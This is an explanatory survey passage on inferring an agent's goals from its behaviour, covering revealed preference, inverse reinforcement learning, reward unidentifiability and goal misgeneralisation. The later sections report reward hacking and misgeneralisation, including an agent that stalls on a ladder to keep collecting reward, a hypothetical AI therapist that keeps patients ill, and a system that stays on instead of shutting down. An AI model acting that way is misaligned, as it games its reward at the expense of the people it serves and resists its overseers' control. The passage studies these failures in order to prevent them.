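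Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if people state their assumptions and keep to suitable cases. But to check whether AI systems are safe, they would rather put them in realistic simulations with other agents and watch how the systems behave. This avoids having to name a goal in advance, though someone still has to decide what to simulate and which behaviour should cause alarm. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that people may later use the systems in ways that nobody thought to simulate.

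## Inferring which goal an agent has from what it does

An observer can measure how strongly a mouse pursues cheese only after thinking of cheese as a possible goal. Often nobody knows an agent's goal, and an observer has to infer it from the agent's behaviour. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem for decades and have repeatedly found that the same behaviour fits many different goals, some only trivially different and others exact opposites.

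### Choices that fit some utility function

Economists began by inferring preferences from what shoppers buy. Suppose a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have bought another for the same price. In *revealed preference* theory, her choice reveals that she likes her basket at least as much as the other. If the other basket was cheaper, she strictly prefers her own, because she could have had the other and something extra.

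The table gives the prices per kilo on three days. She spends £2 each day.

| Day | Apples | Bread | Cheese | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £2 | £1 | £3 | A kilo of apples |
| Tuesday | £3 | £2 | £1 | A kilo of bread |
| Wednesday | £1 | £3 | £2 | A kilo of cheese |

On Monday she bought apples when she could have bought a kilo of bread and had £1 left, so she prefers apples to bread. Tuesday's choice shows that she prefers bread to cheese, and Wednesday's that she prefers cheese to apples. Her choices on any two of these days are consistent, but all three form a circle, like the preferences of the man with the pizza. No utility function on which more is better can fit all three.

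In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits a utility function on which more is better exactly when it contains no cycle, meaning a chain of baskets in which the shopper reveals that she likes each at least as much as the next, and the last strictly more than the first. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys this result and its many extensions.

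If apples had cost £3 on Wednesday, she couldn't have afforded a kilo of them, so buying cheese would have revealed nothing about how she ranks the two. The circle would be gone. Afriat's method then looks for a utility u for each purchase and a positive number λ for each day, which is roughly what an extra pound would have been worth to her. For any two purchases s and t, these numbers must satisfy

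u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of s − cost of t, both at the prices on day t).

Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for the apples, bread and cheese work, with λ equal to 1, 1 and 2. So do utilities of 10, 9 and 1, with λ equal to 1, 5 and 9. The purchases show how she ranks the three, but not whether bread is almost as good to her as apples. They also don't show whether she would rather have a kilo of apples or ten kilos of cheese, because she never faced a choice like that.

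Without the condition that more is better, a utility function that gives every basket the same number would fit any purchases, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Many agents act in order to be able to do something else later, unlike a shopper whose purchases are independent of one another. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem of inferring such an agent's goal. Reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward, whereas *inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from the agent's policy, or recordings of its behaviour, together with a model of the environment. This requires an assumption about how goals and behaviour are linked. Ng and Russell assume that the agent acts optimally, so they look for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal.

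Inferring an agent's reward function can be more useful than copying its behaviour, because the function is usually shorter and may still apply when the environment changes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of an economist who wants to know what workers value in a job and an engineer who watches expert helicopter pilots so that a machine can learn to fly like them.

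Imagine a robot in a house with two rooms, a kitchen and a library. At each step it can stay where it is or go to the other room. We observe that it always leaves the kitchen and then stays in the library. Suppose its reward depends only on the room where it ends each step, K for the kitchen and L for the library. It can always reach either room in one step, so its choice now doesn't limit its choices later, and its policy is optimal exactly when L ≥ K.

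We learn nothing else about K and L, so K = 0 and L = 1 fits, as do K = 0 and L = 100, or K = −5 and L = −4. K = L = 0 also fits, in which case the robot gains nothing anywhere and just happens to go to the library. Larger environments have more inequalities, one for each state and each action the agent could have taken there instead, but the all-zero reward always satisfies all of them.

Another kind of ambiguity appears if the reward can depend on the robot's move and not just on where it ends up. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a way to change a reward without changing which policies are optimal. We pick any number Φ for each state and add

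γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each move. Here γ is the discount factor, which says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The table shows what happens to the robot's rewards if γ is 0.9 and Φ is 0 for the kitchen and 10 for the library.

| Move | Original reward | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen to library | 1 | 10 |
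| Stay in the library | 1 | 0 |
| Library to kitchen | 0 | −10 |

With the original reward, the robot wants to be in the library, while with the new one it wants to enter the library and not leave, and being there is worth nothing. A robot that starts in the kitchen and goes to the library for good collects the same total either way, although most people would say the two rewards give it different terminal goals. It collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under the original reward and 10 all at once under the new one.

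Computer scientists call the added terms *shaping* terms. When we add them up along any path, each Φ cancels against the one from the next step, except for the −Φ of the starting state. The robot can't change where it started, so the terms don't affect its choices, whatever the layout of the house. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added reward leaves the robot's choices unchanged in every environment.

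How much this matters depends on what we want to use the reward for. Skalse and Abate (2024) remark in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that we need an agent's true preferences to understand its motives, but not if we only want to imitate it. The shaping terms are harmless for imitation and for predicting an agent that acts optimally.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible, with a penalty for large rewards. For the robot, this means making L high and K low. This is a sensible guess, and it rules out the all-zero reward, but the robot's behaviour supports this reward no more than it supports the others.

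### Agents that make mistakes

Suppose the robot heads for the library only 80% of the time, whichever room it is in. If the library is better, an optimal robot would always go there. The only rewards that make this behaviour optimal are those with K = L, but hardly anyone watching the robot would conclude that it values the two equally.

*Maximum entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2008, allows for mistakes by assuming that the agent is more likely to choose an action the better it is:

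P(action a in state s) = e^Q(s, a) / (sum of e^Q(s, b) over all actions b).

Q(s, a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows. MacDermott and colleagues used the same curve to score how goal-directed a mouse is.

Under this assumption the mistakes become informative. The robot chooses the library four times as often as the kitchen, so e^(L − K) = 4 and L − K = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If it chose the library 99% of the time, the difference would be ln 99 ≈ 4.6. The all-zero reward no longer fits, because a robot with that reward would choose each room half the time. (These figures take the robot's noisiness as the unit.)

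Economists arrived at the same formula by assuming instead that people always choose the best option, but that each option has a random extra appeal the observer can't see. Kang proves that, with the right scaling, the two models predict exactly the same behaviour. So an observer can't tell from someone's behaviour whether she chose partly at random or had reasons the observer couldn't see.

Shaping terms are still a problem. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a given policy. For any function ν that assigns a number to each state, the reward

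r(s, a) = ln P(a in s) + ν(s) − γ × (expected ν of the next state)

produces exactly that policy, and ν is then the value of each state. We can set ν to zero everywhere. For a mouse that usually finds its way through a maze to some cheese, this gives a reward that depends on how often it makes each turn and has nothing to do with the cheese. It fits the mouse's behaviour perfectly.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that we can narrow down the rewards that could explain an agent's behavior if we also see it act with a different discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment. For example, a mouse that wanted cheese would presumably learn new turns if its maze were rebuilt.

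A worse problem is that people's mistakes aren't random. A hotel guest might ask every evening for a wake-up call at six, then go back to sleep every morning. A model that allows only for random mistakes can treat one such morning as a mistake, but after thirty it has to infer that she prefers to sleep, and perhaps that she wants the calls for their own sake.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

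Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer about an agent's preferences if we don't know how rational it is. They divide the agent into a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both. To make this task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy and environment completely and can therefore predict everything the agent will do.

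Even so, at least three quite different accounts fit the robot that always goes to the library.

| Planner | Reward for the library | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: chooses the actions with the highest total reward | 1 | Goes to the library |
| Anti-rational: chooses the actions with the lowest total reward | −1 | Goes to the library |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed rule and ignores the reward | 0 | Goes to the library |

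Every reward fits the agent's behavior, since we can pair it with an indifferent planner, which does what the agent does whatever the reward is.

This ambiguity is much more harmful than shaping terms. To help the robot, we would hold the library door open on the first account and lock it on the second. Armstrong and Mindermann add that while every reward remains possible, anything a helper does will, under some reward, fall short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

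Watching for longer doesn't help either. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to two physical theories that make all the same predictions. No evidence can change how likely one is relative to the other. This doesn't matter in physics, because either theory will do for making predictions, but it matters for goals if we intend to act on them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the anti-rational robot hypothesis by preferring the simplest account that fits the behavior, as scientists do. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. Their argument has four steps.

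1. If we have a planner and a reward that fit, we can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward. The account therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
2. The indifferent planner with a reward of zero needs only that program and a few extra lines. It is about as simple as any account can be. The same is true of a planner that looks one step ahead and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the agent does.
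3. Turning a rational planner with reward R into an anti-rational planner with reward −R takes two minus signs, so these accounts are about equally simple.
4. The account we are looking for has to say which of a person's actions are mistakes, and how bad each one is. This information isn't in the policy, so the account is probably longer than the others.

The first three steps depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the language express a few basic operations briefly. They offer the fourth step only as a conjecture. One of their reasons for it is an experiment in which people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's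 planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do about Allais's gambles.

The third step is the hardest to dispute, because it holds even if the conjecture is false. If the intended account were the simplest, its mirror image would still be only two minus signs longer.

The second step is less worrying for some machines. The shortest program that produces a chess computer's moves probably searches for a win. An indifferent planner would have to contain that search, including its goal, just as some of the devices that Orseau and colleagues discussed contain planners.

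### Assumptions about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and can't get them from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to Hume's point that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". People can judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

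The probability of some behaviour, given a reward R, is

P(behaviour given R) = sum over all planners p of P(behaviour given R and p) × P(p).

We can't calculate this without P(p), the probability of each planner before we see any behaviour. Maximum entropy methods in effect give one noisy planner a probability of 1.

A more realistic planner helps explain the hotel guest's behavior. Psychologists have found that people often discount *hyperbolically*, which means they give extra weight to the immediate future. Such a guest may prefer in the evening to get up at six, but prefer to sleep when the phone rings. Skalse and Abate cite work from 2016 that builds an approximation of this into inverse reinforcement learning. The model explains both the phone calls and the sleeping, but we still have to decide whether her evening or her morning preference is the real one.

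In a 2021 study, Chan and colleagues tried many planners from behavioural psychology. A wrong planner could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the planner became more accurate. That is encouraging, since no model of human planning will be exactly right.

A system can also learn the link between goals and behaviour from examples. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system on behaviour whose reward is already known, then uses it to predict the reward behind new behaviour. The system came close to the best possible score on an existing test with agents that make systematic mistakes. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the known rewards provide information that observing behaviour can't. Such rewards are easy to get for simulated robots, but for people, someone would have to say what they really wanted.

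Inferring an agent's goals while it is still learning requires another assumption, because its early behaviour may be a poor guide to them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume either that the agent's average loss from not knowing the best policy shrinks towards zero, or that its behaviour approaches that of the noisy planner. They prove guarantees for some methods of inference and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

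Looking inside the agent might also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one other hand can beat. She calls, perhaps because she wants money and expects to win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he has the one hand that beats hers. Either goal would explain the call, even though one requires her to win the hand and the other requires her to lose it.

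If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimates its chance of winning from the cards and then calls when that chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and then calls when it is low. But we would have to know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning.

### Changing the environment

We could also watch Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study how much an observer can learn from experiments like this. They set aside differences between reward functions that never affect behaviour, such as multiplying all rewards by ten, and ask whether experiments can reveal the rest.

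In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. An observer can move the walls to find out that y is rewarding too, and that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

If the observer can make any action lead anywhere, a few experiments are enough. The observer pairs up the states and, for each pair, lets the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to the other. It then pairs up the preferred states and repeats the process until one is left. It finds the worst state in the same way. Finally, it places each of the other states between the best and the worst by varying the odds of a gamble, as we did with the week at the seaside.

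The observer can test all the remaining states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states, it takes about 7 experiments to find the best, 7 to find the worst, and 7 more to place all the others to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Real observers can't freely change where an agent's actions lead. So Amin and Singh also consider an observer that can only put up walls, in a grid of 100 squares where one square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. They tried many versions of Ng and Russell's method on a single maze, and even the best was wrong about some square's reward by more than 5. Amin and Singh's own method uses a series of mazes, each time choosing the one that should rule out the most reward assignments still possible.

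An observer may not need to know the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a 2022 proof that what we infer from several environments carries over to new ones if those environments differ enough, even when we haven't fully identified the reward.

All this depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to act optimally in every maze, including ones it has never seen, and its reward has to stay the same throughout. Amin and Singh also assume that the reward depends only on the state, which excludes a robot that wants to enter the library but not to be there. Arghal and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

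The experiments also don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, since an anti-rational agent with reward −R behaves the same as a rational agent with reward R in every maze. They don't rule out the all-zero reward either, though an agent that wanted nothing would behave consistently across twenty mazes only by coincidence.

Still, we can learn a lot from a simple experiment if we are considering only a few possible goals. Researchers only had to move the coin in the coin agent's world to rule out that the agent was simply pursuing the coin.

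### Predicting decisions in a new environment

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may also be wrong about what its actions will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict in that case. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of each decision in the original environment. The observer can see those effects, including the resulting utility, but not the model.

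In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, with the goal of maximizing the number of patients who are well. The table shows what would happen to 100 patients under each treatment. Blood pressure also affects the disease, and 40 of the 100 patients have blood pressure at a certain level.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at this level who are well | 20 | 40 |
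| Patients at this level who are ill | 20 | 0 |
| Patients at other levels | 60 | 60 |

Now suppose that all the patients also take a second drug that puts their blood pressure at this level. Treatment 1 worked for everyone who was already at this level, so it looks better. But we have never seen how the other 60 do at this level, and they may differ in ways that nobody has recorded. The AI system's model could predict that anywhere from 0 to 60 of them will be well. The system may therefore expect treatment 1 to leave between 40 and 100 patients well, and treatment 0 between 20 and 80.

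The *preference gap* between two treatments is the difference between the utilities the AI system expects from them. For treatment 1 over treatment 0, it could be as low as 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.4. For treatment 0 over treatment 1, it could be as low as 0.20 − 1.00 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so we can't exclude either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues describe two models that both fit everything in the table. In the first, treatment 1 would leave 80 patients well and treatment 0 would leave 20, while in the second, treatment 1 would leave 40 well and treatment 0 would leave 80. Even though we know this AI system's goal exactly and have seen everything it can do in its original environment, we still don't know which treatment it will choose.

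The general theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. When utility is either 0 or 1 and the AI system knows nothing more about the individual patient, we can rule out a treatment e if and only if there is another treatment d for which

P(well and at this level, under d) > P(well and at this level, under e) + P(not at this level, under e).

The left side is the worst the AI system could expect from d, and the right side is the best it could expect from e. The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was already common. Suppose 90 of the 100 patients had been at this level, and all 90 were well under treatment 1 but only 45 under treatment 0. The AI system would then expect at least 90 to be well with treatment 1 and at most 55 with treatment 0, so we could be sure it wouldn't choose treatment 0.

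Observing the AI system in several environments tightens the bounds. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, we can't rule out any decision.

So far we have assumed that the AI system's utility is the one we observe. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned its own measure of health. If at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by our measure are also healthy by the system's, the lower bounds fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and we can infer nothing from the system's past behaviour about which treatment it will choose.

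## Telling ends from means

Two goals that fit the same behaviour are especially hard to separate when one is a means to the other. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she likes by watching her choices. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may hate them and eat them only to be healthy. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

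If vegetables are always the healthier choice, watching more of Alice's dinners won't show whether she wants vegetables or health, because both goals rank her options in the same order. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Inferred rewards are ambiguous in other ways too, but this ambiguity is hard to avoid because the better a means works, the more consistently it occurs with its end.

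### Breaking the link

To find out what Alice wants, we can break the link between vegetables and health and see which she pursues. There are at least three ways to do this.

| What changes | If she likes vegetables | If she wants health and prefers the taste of ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Vegetables | Vegetables |
| A shop starts selling ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables | Vegetables | Ice cream |
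| A pill keeps her healthy whatever she eats | Vegetables | Ice cream |
| Her vegetables turn out to be no healthier than ice cream | Vegetables | Ice cream |

This test is better at ruling ends out than at establishing them. If Alice switches to ice cream, we know she wasn't choosing vegetables for their own sake. If she sticks with vegetables after taking the pill, we know only that she isn't eating them for her health. She might be trying to impress a vegetarian friend, and to test that we would have to break that link as well. We can never be quite sure we have thought of every purpose the vegetables might serve.

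Alice also has to believe that the link is broken. If she doesn't trust the pill, she will keep eating vegetables she dislikes, and even if she does trust it, she may keep eating them for a while out of habit. She may also have both goals. If she quite likes vegetables and also cares about her health, she might switch only for very good ice cream, so it helps to vary what she has to give up.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) formalise a closely related test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome when some other action would become just as good for the agent if that outcome were guaranteed under it. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed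 anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

This test separates what an agent is after from side effects, but both means and ends pass it. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans first. If someone guaranteed the beans, the robot would skip that step, so by this test it intends to get the beans as well as the coffee. Ward and colleagues want this result because their definition is meant to include instrumental goals. To find out whether the beans are only a means to the coffee, we have to guarantee the coffee and see whether the robot still goes for the beans.

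Changing only one thing at a time is also hard. Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, with a user asking whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. Once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, so the first answer was apparently meant to get an ambulance. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but the test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives.

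Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test matches an agent's actual reasons if the agent responds optimally to every change and changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better. Language models meet these conditions only roughly.

### What happens when a reward treats a means as an end

Marklund and colleagues show that a machine that gets credit for intermediate steps can produce the worst possible result, even though it has a reason to do what a person would do on the way to the goal. The harm seems minor in Alice's case, where an assistant that mistakes a means for an end will cook a lot of vegetables.

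They judge a policy by its average reward per step in the long run. Let r be the true reward, which expresses the person's terminal goals, and let V be the value of each state under the best policy. A mistaken reward r̂ *conflates* the two if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the mistaken reward is simply the value. The numbers c and k allow for a different unit and zero point.

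Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

- In the *common state* the reward is 0. Moving leads to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains where it is.
- At the *instrumental goal* the reward is −1. Moving leads to the terminal goal, and staying keeps the agent where it is.
- At the *terminal goal* the reward is a large number M. The agent then goes back to the common state.

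With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends 100 steps in the common state on average, then one step at each of the two goals. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, an average of 0.97 per step, the best possible. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 at every step.

We set the value of the common state to zero. An agent at the instrumental goal has skipped an average wait of 100 steps, each worth 0.97 on average, so this state has a value of about 97.06. The terminal goal has a value of 100 − 0.97 = 99.03. The instrumental goal therefore has the lowest reward but almost the highest value, and mixing even a little value into the reward makes it look much better. The table shows the results for c = 1 and k = 0.

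| Degree of conflation β | Average mistaken reward for always moving | Average mistaken reward for staying at the instrumental goal | True average reward of the policy that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 1.02 | 3.90 | −1 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 97.06 | −1 |

The switch happens when β is just over 0.02. An agent can reach the terminal goal only about once in 102 steps, so its 100 points average about 1 point per step. The agent does better by staying in any state that gives more than that at every step, and a 2% share of the value is enough to make the instrumental goal such a state.

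Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. However small the degree of conflation, every policy optimal for the mistaken reward has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. In this example the critical β is roughly ε + 1/M, so it shrinks towards zero as the terminal goal becomes rarer and more valuable.

This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's result that shaping terms are harmless. Without discounting, an agent that stays put gets nothing from shaping terms, whereas it gets a conflated reward again at every step. Rewarding progress is therefore much safer than rewarding position. Marklund and colleagues mention a related reward, the *advantage* of an action, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. At the instrumental goal, moving has an advantage of 0 and staying has −1.97, so the agent moves on. Rewarding the exact advantage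 leaves the best policy unchanged, although agents trained on learned approximations of it have done poorly.

### How reward learning makes this mistake

Designers sometimes reward intermediate steps on purpose, to speed up learning. But a reward can also mix ends with means unintentionally. In a common method from 2017, people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and say which they prefer. A program then looks for a reward function that explains their answers, assuming that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward.

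People also care about where a clip ends. Someone who wants only to win at chess will prefer the clip in which her side captures the queen, even though neither side has won yet. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that people score each clip by its total reward plus the value of its final state, and that their mistakes follow the maximum entropy formula.

The second theorem concerns clips of a single step. Suppose both clips in each pair start from the same state, the comparisons link all the states together, and the data are unlimited. Then the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant. The starting state's reward is the same in both clips and cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two final states. But the program models the choice using only rewards, so it learns the difference in value as a difference in reward. In the example, a person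 who sees one clip end at the instrumental goal and another in the common state will prefer the first by a margin of 97.06, and the program will assign the instrumental goal 97.06 more reward than the common state.

That is the bottom row of the table. By the third theorem, the agent then gets the worst possible average whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²). For ε = 0.01, this threshold is about 1.01, barely above the 1 that M must exceed for the terminal goal to be worth the trip. Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, so the program learns some mixture of reward and value, but even a small share of value can cause the failure.

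Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a remedy: have the program fit a reward and a value at the same time. They simulated two people who both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One of them wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on one side and come back on the other, so she places a high value on all the corners. The two make different choices, but the program recovered the same reward from both. With clips that ended in different states, it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards.

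Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state. The person then expects the same future after either clip, so only the rewards within the clips can explain her choice. Alice's pill works the same way, because it makes the consequences of the two meals equal, so they differ only in taste.

### Which environments are dangerous

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is sensitive to conflation when it has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often and high-value states that the agent can visit often but whose reward is well below average.

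The first property matters a great deal. If ε is 1 in the example and M stays at 100, the agent can reach the terminal goal every third step. Even a reward that consists entirely of value then does no harm, because the average mistaken reward is 33.3 for always moving and 33 for staying at the instrumental goal, so the agent still moves on.

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. In a 2018 experiment, researchers trained an agent to play the game using a reward learned from human feedback. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the agent's reward.

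Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. If the learned reward gives credit for each short success, and cured patients stop coming, the AI therapist earns the most reward by keeping the request at one minute forever. In another example, the designers want a system to shut down, and the learned reward gives credit for steps towards shutdown. The system might then stay on to keep taking those steps. This differs from the usual worry, in which staying on is a means to almost any goal.

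It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The first theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They think their definition is probably too strict for real systems, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The result about reward learning assumes unlimited data, and the misalignment theorem that builds on it also assumes the person knows the true value of every state. Still, the agent on the ladder shows that the failure doesn't depend on these idealisations.

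### Keys and chests

A system can also treat a means as an end when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They rewarded it only for opening chests, but it learned to collect keys as an end in itself. Each key opened one chest, so an agent that collected every key and ran into chests along the way did very well.

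The agent was then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Half of the keys were now useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the pictures, in the corner of the screen, of the keys it already held.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

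"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralisation using Orseau and colleagues' method for telling agents from devices. It occurs when a system earns a low reward in a new environment but a goal still explains its behaviour better than a fixed rule does. This excludes systems that are merely confused. On a small grid, the definition correctly identified a policy that went to the goal's old position and excluded one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

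The same paper offers evidence on whether the agent that ignored the coin had a goal or only a habit. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall where the coin used to be. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, which suggests that it was only moving right. But the part of the system that estimates value gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The part that chose actions and the part that estimated value had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is hard to say what goal the system as a whole had.

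The obvious remedy is to break the link during training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the task with 3 keys and 10 chests in most mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. Ordinary training produced agents that pursued keys too much until about 10% of the mazes were of the second kind. In another task, where a mouse had to learn to seek cheese instead of the dish it usually lay on, separating the two in 1% of cases was enough.

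A few exceptions may not be enough to remove a wrong goal, because training is never perfect. If pursuing keys and pursuing chests lead to different behavior in only 1% of mazes, an agent that earns no reward in those mazes loses at most 1% of the possible reward. Training that stops within 1% of the best result therefore can't be relied on to remove the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore let a second program choose the mazes by searching for those with high *regret*, where the agent's score falls furthest short of the best possible. In these mazes, the means tends to no longer lead to the end. They prove that an agent with nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret can't have this problem in any mixture of the same mazes.

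In practice the method usually helped, but its most flexible version did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. That version had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own attempts, and the agent had rarely scored well where chests were scarce. When the program could calculate the best score exactly, the method worked even if only one maze in 100,000 had plenty of keys. The method also requires a reward that is correct in these unusual cases, where designers are most likely to have made a mistake.

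When two features that went together in training are separated, it is hard to predict which one an agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained in two stages were still somewhat drawn to the features of the first goal after the second stage, even when those features no longer brought any reward. So an agent may well keep pursuing a means it learned early, long after that means has stopped being useful.

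### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues ran a similar experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave the model a text map of a grid, and it had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model needed a key. It picked up the key and reached the goal in every run.

Another version had a key but no door, and the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the suboptimal moves headed towards the key. A third version had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

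The model clearly favored keys, but this is weak evidence that getting them was a terminal goal. When the key was off the shortest route, the model ignored it in 83% of runs, unlike Langosco and colleagues' agent, which routinely took detours to reach keys. When two routes were equally short, taking the one with the key added no distance, so even a very slight preference for keys could have determined the choice.

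Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the instructions described keys and doors in detail and included a reminder, marked as important, that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. The model may instead have taken this reminder too seriously and fetched a key for a door that wasn't there. In that case, it was still treating the key as a means, like Alice eating vegetables because she doesn't trust the pill. Repeating the experiment without the reminder would help tell these explanations apart.

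One way to try to avoid such puzzles is to look inside the model. Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover the model's map of the grid, and the best general probe identified around 70% of squares correctly. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even on a 15-by-15 grid, but it was poor at finding walls.

About 82% of the model's moves were optimal on the map the probe recovered. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on that map. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

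Another probe predicted the model's next moves from its activity. It got the first move right 42% of the time before the model had reasoned in writing about what to do, and 66% of the time afterwards. Accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% to 60% over the same period. Before the reasoning, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model's activity therefore contains some information about a plan of several steps.

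The map and the plan don't show whether reaching the goal square is a means or an end. A model whose final goal was to reach the square could have the same map and route as one that went there only because the user asked. The probes also covered only grids without keys, and a plan that passes through a key would look the same whether the key was a means or an end.

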